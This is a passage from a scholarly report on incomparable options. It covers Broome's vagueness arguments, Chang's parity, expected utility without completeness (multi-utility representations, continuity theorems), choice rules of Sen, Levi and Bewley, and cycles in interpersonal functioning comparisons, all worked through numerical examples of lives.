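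Broome used to think such lopsided cases were impossible. According to his collapsing principle, if X is clearly not better than Y, and it is unclear whether Y is better than X, then Y is clearly better than X. This would make A clearly better than E. Any zone of clear gaps with vague edges would have lopsided cases around it, so the principle rules out clear gaps.

Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, having been convinced by a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. Elson likes to holiday in large countries, and size makes no other difference to him. China is clearly large, Ireland clearly isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is clearly not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is clearly better, which requires France to be clearly large. The same reasoning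 about France and China implies that France is clearly not large, which is a contradiction.

Broome considers this example contrived and thinks the principle may well hold in ordinary cases. Lives A and E suggest that it may not. A's lead over E depends on whether a disputed weight counts as reasonable, because E is ahead at that weight. Calling A clearly better would ignore the dispute. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also doubts that vagueness rules out real gaps, and describes a formal model that allows both.

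Broome's second argument is about degrees. B+ seems closer than B to being better than A. Vagueness explains this, because every sharpening that puts B ahead of A also puts B+ ahead of A, and some other sharpenings put only B+ ahead. If both pairs are clear gaps, then B and B+ are equally clearly not better than A, and it is harder to explain why B+ seems closer. Broome grants that a defender of clear gaps could explain it with more theory. Sen's approach can already explain it, since more of the reasonable weights favour B+ over A than favour B over A, whether the weights are meanings of "better" or opinions that a reasonable person might hold.

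So neither argument gives Sen much reason to give up clear gaps. He says that completeness is not "an analytical necessity", since the mathematics of rankings allows unranked pairs. This is a fair reply to someone who simply assumes that one of two lives must be at least as good as the other, but it doesn't refute Broome, who offers reasons and admits that his formal ones are inconclusive.

### Parity

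Chang rejects all of these explanations for at least some hard cases. In her best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Mozart would still not be more creative than Michelangelo. She thinks the two are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

Most philosophers assume that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis. She asks us to imagine people who recognize only "better" and "worse". They would conclude that two equally good things cannot be compared, because they overlook the relation of being equally good. She thinks that people who recognize only three relations may be making the same mistake by overlooking a fourth.

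Chang argues in small steps that such pairs are comparable. C = (1, 1) is clearly comparable with A, because it is worse. Raising C's score for public life a little at a time eventually turns it into B. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So B must be comparable with A too. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, they are on a par.

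Critics have attacked this argument, and *Parity and Comparability* focuses on the claim that such pairs are comparable. Chang herself says that the argument looks like a sorites, which reasons that a heap stays a heap as grains are removed one at a time, but she denies that it depends on vagueness. In the running example, the life (1, 1.6) is not ahead of A at any reasonable weight, but (1, 1.61) is ahead at r = 1/5, so the weights no longer agree and the pair becomes unranked. Someone who accepts Sen's method therefore has little reason to grant that small steps preserve comparability.

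Chang has a separate argument against treating apparent gaps as vagueness. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the matter by deciding how to use the word "bald". But if someone can't tell whether investment banking or interior design would be a better career, deciding to call banking "better" doesn't answer the question. Chang thinks anxiety about an important decision doesn't fully explain this, because a teacher who can't rank two very different finger paintings doesn't settle which is more beautiful by stipulation either, even if nothing depends on it.

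This identifies a real difference between the examples, but perhaps not between vagueness and parity. A legislature can stipulate when a patient counts as dead, and people may still wonder whether a borderline patient has really died. Some vague words stand for things we care about, and stipulating a meaning may not answer our question about them. Chang responds to a similar suggestion by saying that its supporters need to explain why stipulation would settle some vague questions and not others. That demand seems reasonable, but it doesn't refute the suggestion.

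### Can a maximizer represent parity?

If A and B are on a par, giving each life a single number will misrepresent them, just as it would if there were a gap between them. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, considers whether a range of numbers would do better. Joshua Gert had proposed that one thing is better than another only if its entire range lies above the other's.

On Sen's weights, A ranges from 1.8 to 3, B from 2.2 to 2.5, and B+ from 2.3 to 2.6. Gert's rule correctly leaves A and B unranked. But the ranges of B and B+ also overlap, so the rule does not rank B+ above B, although B+ has the higher value at every weight. This happens because a range records only the highest and lowest values, not which value belongs to which weight. Chang rejects Gert's rule for failing basic requirements on comparison, and doubts that any reasonable rule for ranges can represent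 parity.

A different definition of parity might suit a maximizer better. As Andersson and Herlitz explain, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines X as better than Y if everyone is rationally required to prefer X, and the two as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. If each weight from 1/5 to 1/2 gives a permissible set of preferences, a maximizer can adopt one set and act on it without claiming that A is better than B. But this relies on Rabinowicz's account of value, whereas Chang wants parity to be a relation in its own right. On her view, a maximizer's preference for A does not establish how A compares with B.

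### When the explanation changes the choice

For a single choice between A and B, most of these disagreements make no practical difference. Sen allows either life, and those who explain the gap as vagueness can do the same, because each life is best on some sharpening. Chang allows either if the two are on a par. The ignorance view is the exception, because someone who assigns probabilities to the weights may have reason to choose A.

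Chang allows either life for different reasons than Sen does. She holds that a choice can be justified only if the options can be compared, and Andersson and Herlitz report that she considers it insufficient for an option to be maximal. Parity therefore supports Sen's permission to choose A or B, but not his general rule. When two options are truly incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them, Sen still allows either, but Chang thinks that practical reason fails to justify choosing either one.

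Chang thinks a person can commit to one of the options, which creates a new reason for it and may make it the better choice. Someone who commits to public life might then have most reason to choose B. A person may instead "drift", which means choosing an option for the reasons it already has, without committing to it. Sen's rule permits both, but he doesn't say that choosing B can make it better.

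The disagreement is starker over life D, which is maximal but does not rank first at any weight. Andersson and Herlitz attribute to Broome a rule for vague cases that allows an option only if, on some sharpening, it is at least as good as every alternative. Someone who follows this rule and treats the weights as sharpenings will reject D, which Levi's rule also excludes but Sen would accept.

The explanations also imply different assessments of a series of choices. Broome adapts an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student in wartime France must either stay with his mother or join the Free French in Britain. On the first day he could travel by a fairly safe route, but he chooses to stay. On the second day only a more dangerous route is left, and he chooses to go, so he makes a more dangerous journey than he could have made the day before.

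If staying is unranked with both journeys, each of his choices is permissible on its own, and it is hard to say what he did wrong. If the case is one of vagueness, he definitely made a mistake, because on every sharpening either the safe journey is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous one. Under vagueness, someone who gives up B+ for A and then A for B has also definitely made a mistake, although it may not be definite which exchange it was. The first exchange is a loss when r is below about 0.367 and the second is a loss when r is above 1/3, so at least one is a loss at every weight.

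Broome accepts this verdict and counts it in favour of vagueness, but Chang rejects it. In her example, a person turns down banking for interior design and later leaves design for a banking job with no year-end bonus. She sees this as part of the freedom to change direction in life, even at a loss, and argues that vagueness cannot account for that freedom.

The views are closer in practice than this suggests. Broome does not think that the student, having stayed on the first day, must stay on the second. The mistake may have been staying in the first place, and leaving late, though more dangerous, may be a way to correct it. So on his view the two choices together are wrong, but neither is clearly forbidden when the student comes to make it. Whether others could exploit someone who chooses like this is a separate question. If the student could choose among all three options at once, every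 view would rule out the dangerous journey, because the safer one is better.

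## The view that expected utility can do without completeness

Some economists accept that certain options are unranked and change expected utility theory to allow for this. They drop completeness from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and keep transitivity, independence and some form of continuity. An agent whose ranking satisfies the remaining axioms has a set of utility functions instead of one. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. Economists call this set a multi-utility representation of the ranking.

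### From one function to a set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that the completeness axiom was an appropriate idealization, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). They also envisioned giving each outcome several numbers instead of one, but did not develop the idea.

The mathematician Robert Aumann developed the first systematic theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962). He still used a single utility function, but placed weaker conditions on it. If X is better than Y, X must have the higher expected utility, and if they are equally good, their expected utilities must be the same. If X and Y are unranked, the function may order them either way. In the running example, valuing each life at r = 0.4 meets these conditions.

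Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that an agent maximizing a function like this always chooses a maximal option, because anything better would have scored higher. But a single function also ranks A and B, so it does not show where the original ranking is incomplete.

A set of functions solves this problem, because some can assign A the higher value while others assign it to B. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004) that such a set exists under conditions close to the standard ones.

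### The theorem

The result is simplest when there are finitely many outcomes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it as follows. Suppose that every lottery is at least as good as itself. The ranking then satisfies transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when Eᵤ(p) ≥ Eᵤ(q) for every u in U,

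where Eᵤ(p) is the expected value of u under lottery p. The ranking is complete exactly when a single function is enough, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a special case.

The proof uses the independence axiom, which implies that whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the difference between their probabilities, p − q. Call a difference favourable if it makes p at least as good as q. Positive multiples and sums of favourable differences are also favourable, so the favourable differences form a cone with its point at zero. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its surface. Any such cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each with a flat boundary through zero. Each half-space corresponds to a utility function, which gives p at least as high an expected value as q when p − q lies in that half-space. If the ranking is complete and not everything is equally good, the cone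 is a single half-space.

Dubra and colleagues extended the theorem to infinitely many outcomes, as long as they form a compact metric space. Roughly, this means that there is a distance between any two outcomes, that the outcomes do not extend to infinity, and that no limiting cases are missing. Lives with two scores between 0 and 10 are an example. The continuity condition is that if one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p is at least as good as q. The functions in the set are then continuous too.

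Very different-looking sets of functions can represent the same ranking. One can multiply the functions in a set by positive numbers, add them together, add constants and take limits. Two sets represent the same ranking exactly when these operations generate the same collection of functions from both. Applied to a single function, these operations do little more than change its zero and its unit, which are the only things the original theorem does not determine.

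McCarthy and colleagues asked how far the theorem extends beyond this setting. They considered a weaker condition called mixture continuity, which requires rankings to survive limits only when the proportions of a mixture change. Whether it is sufficient depends on the dimension of the space, roughly the number of independent directions in which lotteries can differ. Mixture continuity is enough if these directions can be listed one after another, even in an infinite list. When there are too many to list, some rankings satisfy independence and mixture continuity but have no multi-utility representation. The lotteries in Dubra and colleagues' theorem have too many directions to list when there are infinitely many outcomes, so their theorem needs a stronger continuity condition.

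McCarthy and colleagues also found an extra condition, countable domination, that makes the result hold in large spaces. It requires a list of comparisons such that any lottery's lead over another is at most a finite multiple of some lead on the list. If value is linear in the scores, one comparison is enough for the running example, even with infinitely many possible lives. A is ahead of C at every weight in the range, so a large enough multiple of that lead exceeds any other lead at every weight. McCarthy and colleagues left open whether the stronger requirement that the ranking survive all limits is enough in every space.

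### Sen's weights as utility functions

The intersection approach fits the theorem if value is linear in the scores. Each weight r then gives one utility function,

uᵣ(x₁, x₂) = r x₁ + x₂,

and one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as high an expected value at every r from 1/5 to 1/2. So people who disagree about the weights can rank risky policies in the same way as they rank lives.

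Only the two extreme weights need checking, because every function in between is a weighted average of the functions at the extremes. For example, the value of a life at r = 1/3 is 5/9 of its value at 1/5 plus 4/9 of its value at 1/2. A lottery that is at least as good at both extremes is therefore at least as good everywhere in the range. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the expected scores of X and Y, then X is at least as good as Y when

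d₁/5 + d₂ ≥ 0 and d₁/2 + d₂ ≥ 0.

For A and B, the differences are 3 and −1. The first sum is −0.4 and the second is 0.5, so A is not at least as good as B. Reversing the comparison changes both signs, so B is not at least as good as A either.

The linear formula also assumes risk neutrality, so a coin toss between nourishment scores of 0 and 4 is exactly as good as a certain score of 2. If a score of 0 means starvation, most people would prefer the certain 2. Sen's weights do not settle how to value such gambles, because they come from comparing one life with another.

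A more cautious agent could value a life at the square root of r x₁ + x₂. This would not change the ranking of lives that are certain, since a larger number has a larger square root. But checking only the extreme weights would no longer be enough to rank lotteries. Suppose the agent can have the life (9, 2.2) for certain or a coin toss between (0, 4) and (20, 0). At r = 1/5, both options have an expected utility of 2. At r = 1/2, the certain life has the higher expected utility, 2.588 against 2.581, so it is at least as good at both extremes. But at the intermediate weight r = 0.35, the coin toss has the higher expected utility, 2.323 against 2.313.

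Reasonable people may also disagree about how cautious to be, which would add functions to the set and leave more lotteries unranked. The theorem allows for this, but it derives the functions from a ranking of lotteries, not from Sen's weights, so somebody has to make judgments about risk first.

### Two versions of continuity

The version of continuity in the original theorem has to change, because it requires some mixture of a better and a worse option to be exactly as good as the one between them. In the running example, the life (4, 2) is better than B = (1, 2), and B is better than C = (1, 1). A lottery between (4, 2) and C is better than B if the chance of (4, 2) is at least 0.625, and worse than B if the chance is at most 0.4. For any chance in between, the lottery and B are unranked, so no chance makes them equally good.

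Two other versions of continuity do not require exact equality. Closed continuity requires that if every option in a sequence is at least as good as Y, then so is the option that the sequence approaches, and the same holds for "at most as good as". Open continuity requires that if X is better than Y, then anything close enough to X is also better than Y, and X is also better than anything close enough to Y. For lotteries, this means that X remains better than Y after one mixes a small enough chance of something else into either. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) note in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that open and closed continuity are equivalent when the ranking is complete, but not in general.

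The intersection approach satisfies closed continuity but not open continuity. At r = 1/5, the life (5, 0.8) is worth 1.8, the same as A = (4, 1), and at every higher weight in the range it is worth more, so it is better than A. But (5, 0.79) is worth only 1.79 at r = 1/5, so it is unranked with A. The same is true however small the reduction in public life. A lottery that gives a small chance of C and otherwise (5, 0.8) is also unranked with A, even if the chance of C is one in a billion.

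### Why an incomplete ranking cannot have both

This failure of open continuity isn't peculiar to the example. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that a transitive ranking of a connected space is complete if it ranks at least one option above another and satisfies both open and closed continuity. A connected space is roughly one that is all in one piece. The space of lotteries is connected because one can turn any lottery into any other by gradually changing the mixture.

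The lives A, B and C show why the theorem holds. The collection of all options worse than both A and B contains C but not A. By open continuity, a small enough change to any option in the collection leaves it in the collection.

Members of the collection may approach an option at its edge as a limit. By closed continuity, A and B are each at least as good as this option. It cannot be exactly as good as A, because then B would be at least as good as A, and the two are unranked. For the same reason, it cannot be exactly as good as B. So it is worse than both and belongs to the collection. Someone who starts at C and moves gradually towards A can therefore never leave the collection, which is impossible because A is outside it.

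In the running example, the problem appears when C's nourishment score rises gradually from 1 to 4. At a score of 3, C is still worse than B, because it ties with B at r = 1/2 and is behind at every lower weight. At 3.01, C is slightly ahead at r = 1/2, so it is unranked relative to B.

Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved a version for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. If a transitive ranking satisfies independence and ranks at least one lottery strictly above another, then any two of open continuity, closed continuity and completeness imply the third. Anyone who drops completeness must therefore give up one of the two versions of continuity as well.

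*Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2017) removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes. It also considers a weaker form of open continuity, which says that if X is better than Y, then X mixed with a small enough chance of something worse than Y is still better than Y. Together with independence and closed continuity, this condition allows some gaps, but only between options that have nothing better than both and nothing worse than both. It therefore rules out a gap between A and B, since C is worse than both.

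### Which version to give up

Dubra and colleagues keep closed continuity and give up open continuity, as the intersection approach does, while Evren does the reverse. On his account, one lottery is better than another if every function in the set gives it a strictly higher expected value, and the two are equally good if every function gives them the same expected value. The life (5, 0.8) is then unranked with A, because they tie at r = 1/5. But (5, s) is better than A for every score s above 0.8. As s falls towards 0.8, these lives approach (5, 0.8), which is not at least as good as A, so closed continuity fails.

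Evren acknowledges the drawback that the ranking no longer respects unanimity. Nobody in the dispute about weights thinks that (5, 0.8) is worse than A, and everyone except those who put r at exactly 1/5 thinks it is better. Leaving the two unranked seems wrong if the aim is to collect the comparisons on which people agree. The ranking still respects dominance, because every weight in the range is positive, so a dominating life scores strictly higher at all of them.

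The advantage of Evren's approach is that maximizing any function in the set never leads an agent to choose an option when a better one is available. Under closed continuity, an agent that maximized value at r = 1/5 might choose A over (5, 0.8) because they score equally, even though (5, 0.8) is better. A user of the intersection approach can avoid this by maximizing at a weight strictly between 1/5 and 1/2, where a better option always scores higher.

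Evren also discusses how the economists Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni try to keep open continuity for "better" and closed continuity for "at least as good as" by loosening the connection between the two relations. In the running example, (5, 0.8) would be at least as good as A but not vice versa, yet (5, 0.8) would not count as better. Evren objects that it is then unclear which relation should guide choice. If A is acceptable whenever nothing is better in their sense, the agent may choose A over (5, 0.8), and unanimity fails again.

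McCarthy and Mikkola consider both versions of continuity plausible and call their theorem an impossibility result. They think both versions express the idea that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another. They mention that someone could treat the theorem as a new argument for completeness, because the continuity axioms are much less controversial than completeness.

This argument seems weak in the running example, where nothing is infinitely more or less valuable than anything else. Lowering the public-life score from 0.8 to 0.79 lowers the value of the life by just 0.01 at every weight. The ranking changes abruptly only because "better" requires every weight to give the same ranking, a condition that is either met or not. The traveller who would accept no risk of death, however small, to reach Cardiff is a different case, since no ordinary utility function can represent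 that preference. Someone who already accepts unanimity among reasonable weights as the right test therefore loses little by giving up open continuity.

### Three rules for choosing

A multi-utility representation determines how options compare, but several rules are available for choosing among them. In the set {A, B, D}, Sen's rule permits D = (2, 1.55) because it is maximal, while Levi's excludes it because it is not best at any weight in the range.

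Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues for his rule with a pair of bets. One pays $55 if some event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and the other reverses these payoffs. The agent may also decline both. Suppose every probability for the event is permissible. Declining is then maximal, because each bet has a negative expected value at some probability. But it is never best, because at every probability one of the bets has an expected value of at least $5.

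Levi then changes the payoffs so that each bet wins $45 or loses $55. Declining is now best whenever the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. Sen's rule permits declining in both cases, since the pairwise comparisons are the same, whereas Levi's permits it only in the second. Levi considers Sen's rule defective because it treats the two cases alike. Similarly, in the running example, if D's public-life score were 1.7 instead of 1.55, D would still be unranked with A and with B but would now be best at every weight from 0.3 to 0.35.

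*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) applies the same idea to compromises. Two leaders must decide jointly about a war. One wants to leave at once, the other wants to stay, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. If both place it closer to their worst option than to their best, no averaging of their views will rank it first. D is a compromise of this kind. On a scale from the worst of the three lives to the best, it scores 0.375 at r = 1/5 and 0.1 at r = 1/2. D is also not an especially cautious choice, since B has a higher minimum value across the range (2.2 against 1.95) and A has a smaller maximum shortfall from the best option (0.4 against 0.45).

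One defence of Sen's rule is that D stops being maximal once the agent can randomize. A lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B is worth about 2.07 at r = 1/5 and 2.67 at r = 1/2, while D is worth 1.95 and 2.55. The lottery is better than D at both values, so Sen's rule now excludes D as well. Levi reports that the statistician Peter Walley made the general point that the two rules agree when every mixture of the available options is also available. Evren proves a result of this kind for his own version of the theory.

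Levi replies that such cases are the exception. If every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Levi seems right about many choices between lives. Someone can roll a die to choose between two careers, but the lottery is a real option only if they will abide by the result. When the lottery isn't available, the two rules disagree, and Levi's has the advantage of permitting only choices that some permissible maximizer could make.

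Levi's rule also has a drawback. It permits D in a choice between A and D, and in a choice between B and D, but not when all three are available. Sen's rule never does this. The pattern arises because D is best against A at low weights and against B at high ones, but no single weight makes it best against both. Levi accepts this because, on his view, choosing D over A does not commit the agent to a particular weight.

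In *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley 1986), the economist Truman Bewley drops completeness and assumes inertia, which means that the agent leaves the status quo only for a better alternative. He developed the theory for agents who are unsure which probabilities to use, but the rule works the same way for weights. Someone choosing between lives A and B will keep whichever one they already have.

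| Rule | From {A, B, D} | From {A, D} | From {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen | A, B or D | A or D | A or B |
| Levi | A or B | A or D | A or B |
| Bewley | keep the current life | keep the current life | keep A or B, but leave C for either |

Bewley's rule often reduces the choice to one option, but it does so by favouring the status quo, which the ranking does not support. Someone who has D will keep it, although at every weight some available life is better. The rule also gives no answer when there is no status quo, or when a person leaving C must choose between A and B. A review of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), describes the paper's central problem as making inertia precise and defending it as rational. Inertia seems easier to defend when changing course has disadvantages of its own or is hard to reverse, but the ranking itself could then take these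 into account.

### The objection that the theory does not pick an option

Under expected utility theory, an agent should normally choose the option with the highest expected utility. With a set of utility functions, there may be no option that is highest on all of them. The theorem then describes the gap between A and B more precisely, but the agent still has no way to choose between them.

One reply is that the ordinary theory doesn't always pick one option either, because several options may tie for first place. But an agent with an incomplete ranking will face this situation far more often than a maximizer, because a slight change in one score breaks a tie but can leave unranked options unranked. If the weight is exactly 1/3 and A has a public-life score of 1, A ties with B only when A's nourishment score is exactly 4. If the weight can be anything from 1/5 to 1/2, A and B are unranked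 for every A nourishment score between 3 and 6.

A better reply divides the decision into two stages. The agent first rules out every option that is not maximal, then uses another criterion to choose among the rest. Evren notes that researchers have used models of this kind to explain observed behaviour, such as choices that depend on a reference point. The second criterion might be Bewley's status quo, a coin toss, or a single weight strictly inside the range. A single weight brings back Aumann's function, which always leads to a maximal option. An agent that uses r = 0.4 in the second stage will choose A over B without having to believe that A is better.

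How satisfying this is may depend on what the functions represent. Evren distinguishes two interpretations. In his own theory, each function describes a way in which the agent might reasonably act, so acting on any of them needs no further justification. He compares the kind of agent Dubra and colleagues describe to a group that ranks one option above another only when at least one member is in favour and none objects. If the weights belong to different people, using one person's weight to decide between A and B favours that person, and the others may reasonably ask for a justification.

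Sen would not regard the missing instruction as a fault, but the objection shows that the ranking no longer explains everything the agent does. Two agents with the same set of utility functions can always make opposite choices between A and B. The theorem doesn't require either agent to keep the same second criterion from one choice to the next.

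## Is the intersection ranking coherent, and how much does it rank?

A partial ranking is useful only if it has no cycles and covers enough of the choices people face. The intersection approach has no cycles as long as it ranks lives regardless of who lives them. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z under every reasonable weighting, then so does X above Z. But Sen also wants to compare the lives of different people, who may disagree about what makes a life good. A cycle can then arise if which life is better for each person depends on that person's own values.

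### The indexing problem

Rawls faced this difficulty before Sen did. He compares people by their shares of what he calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, authority, income and wealth, which he thinks people need whatever their plans. His theory allows inequalities in income and authority only if they benefit the least advantaged group, so applying it requires identifying that group. If one group has more income and another has more authority, this takes an index that combines several goods into one measure.

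Fleurbaey (2006) recounts in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* that Rawls thought the problem was manageable, because better-off groups often have more of every good that people hold unequally, so only the worst-off group's goods need weights. Rawls proposed finding these weights by asking which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that weighing several goods against one another is in principle as hard as comparing how well off different people feel, which is the problem Rawls had started with.

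The philosopher Richard Arneson turned the objection into a dilemma. If an official uses the same weights for everyone, some people's lives will be judged by someone else's idea of a good life, which philosophers call perfectionism. If the official uses each person's own preferences instead, he seems to be measuring how well those preferences are satisfied, which is a form of welfarism, the view Rawls was trying to avoid.

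Sen's answer is the intersection approach, which he also uses to compare different people's functionings. In *Liberal Resourcism*, Tungodden and Vallentyne quote him as saying that a person whose functionings dominate someone else's has the more valuable combination.

But Brun and Tungodden (2004) proved in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* that this does not solve the problem, because the intersection approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. Under that principle, a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. Applied to one person at a time, it means that whichever life she prefers is better for her.

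### A cycle with two people

Suppose two people's lives have scores x for nourishment and y for public life. Person 1 cares more about public life and values a life at x + 4y. Person 2 cares more about nourishment and values a life at 4x + y. In the report's notation, her weight ratio r is 1/4 and his is 4. Four comparisons then form a cycle:

1. Person 1 at (20, 20) is better off than person 2 at (10, 10), because she has more of both functionings.
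2. Person 2 is exactly as well off at (10, 10) as at (6, 26), because each is worth 50 to him.
3. Person 2 at (6, 26) is better off than person 1 at (5, 25), because he has more of both.
4. Person 1 is better off at (5, 25) than at (20, 20), because they are worth 105 and 100 to her.

Together, the four comparisons imply that person 1 at (20, 20) is better off than she is at (20, 20). The first and third use dominance between people, and the other two use each person's own ranking. Fleurbaey's general proof uses the same four steps and works whenever two people rank some pair of lives in opposite ways.

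Sen's rule for choosing would not help here. If person 2's second life is (5.9, 25.9) instead of (6, 26), it is worth 49.5 to him, so he prefers (10, 10). The second life still gives him more of both functionings than person 1 has at (5, 25). All four comparisons are now strict, so each situation is worse than another and none is maximal.

The conflict also affects decisions about distribution. Suppose the scores are amounts of two goods, and that moving goods from someone who has more of both to someone who has less of both is an improvement, provided the giver still has more of both afterwards. Person 1 starts with (20, 20) and person 2 with (10, 10). Moving one unit of each good from her to him gives (19, 19) and (11, 11), which is an improvement. She is indifferent between (19, 19) and (3, 23), and he is indifferent between (11, 11) and (7, 27), so by the Pareto principle the distribution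 with (3, 23) for her and (7, 27) for him is just as good. He now has more of both goods, so moving one unit of each from him to her, which gives (4, 24) and (6, 26), is a second improvement. But she values (4, 24) at 100, the same as (20, 20), and he values (6, 26) at 50, the same as (10, 10), so the two improvements have left neither person better off by their own valuation.

Brun and Tungodden's proof is one of several that use transfers like these. Fleurbaey points out that transfers introduce a preference for equality, which might seem to cause the contradiction. The four-step cycle involves no such preference, so dominance and respect for people's own rankings are enough to produce the contradiction.

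### Cycles without a second person

Pattanaik and Xu found in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (2007) that dominance conflicts with even minimal respect for differences between people's values or between the norms of their communities. In *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (2008), they showed that the conflict can arise for a single person whose weights depend on context.

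One example comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A buyer judges cars by comfort and style, and gives more weight to comfort between two Mercedes but to style between two Bentleys. With comfort scored first and style second, the buyer prefers a Mercedes at (8, 4) to a Mercedes at (4, 8), which dominates a Bentley at (3.9, 7.9). The buyer prefers that Bentley to one at (8.1, 4.1), which dominates the first Mercedes. If the buyer also prefers each car to any it dominates, these preferences form a cycle. The same could happen to someone comparing her own life in two countries, if she thinks local norms affect how much each functioning matters.

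Pattanaik and Xu reach their difficulty without assuming that the ranking is complete, and so do Tungodden and Vallentyne, so leaving some pairs unranked is not enough to prevent a cycle. Ranking those pairs would not prevent it either. An expected-utility maximizer that gave each person's situation a number could not satisfy all four comparisons in the two-person example, because they form a cycle and a number would have to be greater than itself.

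The intersection approach violates the weak form of open continuity that Pattanaik and Xu assume, at the edges of its range of weights. This doesn't exempt the approach from their result, because person 1's preference for (5, 25) over (20, 20) is not at an edge and holds under small changes to either life.

### Shared weights

The simplest way to avoid the cycle is to judge everyone by the same weights. If nourishment and public life count equally, person 1 scores 40 at (20, 20) and 30 at (5, 25), while person 2 scores 20 at (10, 10) and 32 at (6, 26). This removes the cycle, but the official now ranks person 1's two lives in the opposite order from person 1 herself, which is what Arneson's charge of perfectionism was about.

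The purpose of the weights can soften the charge. Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, describes them as value judgments about how much each functioning matters for a particular evaluation, and says that no permanent set exists. A government might give nutrition a large weight when planning a food programme without claiming that everyone should organize their life around food. Person 1 could accept that use of the weights and still object if the same weights decided whether she counted as badly off and so qualified for help.

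Sen's range of weights allows a milder version of this reply. Suppose the official accepts every r from 1/5 to 5, which includes both people's own weights. The official then ranks one life above another only if both people would, so the ranking never contradicts either of them. The ranking also has no cycles. It puts (20, 20) above (10, 10) and (6, 26) above (5, 25), but leaves (20, 20) and (5, 25) unranked, because (5, 25) is worth more than (20, 20) at r = 1/5 and less at r = 5.

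The official gives up the idea that a person's own ranking decides which life is better for her. If person 1 moves from (20, 20) to (5, 25), the official cannot record an improvement, even though she prefers the change. Tungodden and Vallentyne consider this unacceptable for a liberal theory, which they think should at least allow that one life can be better for one person and worse for another.

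Sen has some reason to be less troubled. He rejects satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing because people adapt to what they can get, and their rankings of lives may adapt too. Someone who has never had enough to eat may come to give food little weight. Treating her ranking as final would then be the same mistake as treating her contentment as final. But this doesn't justify ignoring everyone's ranking, since person 1 may care about politics without having adapted to anything.

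Sen could also say that the official should give person 1 a capability set containing both lives and let her choose. Fleurbaey replies that the same cycle arises for sets, as it does when each person's set contains just one life. He grants that a badly designed set is less harmful than a badly chosen life, because the person still has some choice. Yet people may want a say in which options their set contains, and an official who can provide only one of two sets must judge which is better for that person.

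### Restricting dominance

Fleurbaey prefers to keep people's own rankings and restrict dominance, which means that someone with more of everything may be worse off. This seems harder to accept at first, but Tungodden and Vallentyne give an example where it sounds right. One person has 100 oranges and 1 apple but cares almost exclusively about apples, while another has 99 oranges and no apples but cares almost exclusively about oranges. It is odd to insist that the apple lover is better off.

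The example is less persuasive for functionings than for fruit. Someone who doesn't care about oranges is no worse off without them, but someone who doesn't care about nourishment still suffers when she is malnourished. Dominance is probably safer for basic functionings such as nourishment, and less safe once both people have enough and differ mainly in what they want to do with their lives.

To compare people without dominance, Fleurbaey uses the fairness approach. One version picks a reference life, such as (1, 1), and finds the multiple of it that each person considers exactly as good as their actual life. Whoever has the higher multiple is better off. Person 1 considers (5, 25) exactly as good as (21, 21), so her multiple is 21. Person 2 considers (6, 26) exactly as good as (10, 10), so his is 10. Person 1 is therefore better off at (5, 25) than person 2 is at (6, 26), even though person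 2 has more of both functionings, so the third step of the cycle fails.

| Method | Person 1 at (20, 20) | Person 1 at (5, 25) | Person 2 at (10, 10) | Person 2 at (6, 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40 | 30 | 20 | 32 |
| Reference life (1, 1) | 20 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Reference life (1, 5) | 4.76 | 5 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

This method avoids both sides of Arneson's dilemma. It relies on how each person orders their own preferences, so nobody imposes weights on anyone, and it doesn't require comparing how much satisfaction people get. Fleurbaey shows that the dilemma arises only if a comparison of two people must depend solely on how much utility each gets from the life they have. The fairness approach also takes into account how they would rank lives that neither leads.

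Dominance still applies to lives that are multiples of the reference, such as (20, 20) and (10, 10). Fleurbaey proves that it cannot apply much more widely. If the ranking is to respect every possible set of preferences, dominance can hold only within what he calls a thin set, where for any two lives, one has at least as much of everything as the other.

The method's weakness is that its results depend heavily on the reference life. If the reference is (1, 5) instead of (1, 1), person 2 at (10, 10) counts as better off than person 1 at (20, 20), who has twice as much of everything. Fleurbaey thinks fairness should guide the choice of reference. For goods, an equal share of the total is a natural reference, but there is no total stock of nourishment and public life to divide. Choosing a reference for functionings may therefore be as controversial as choosing weights.

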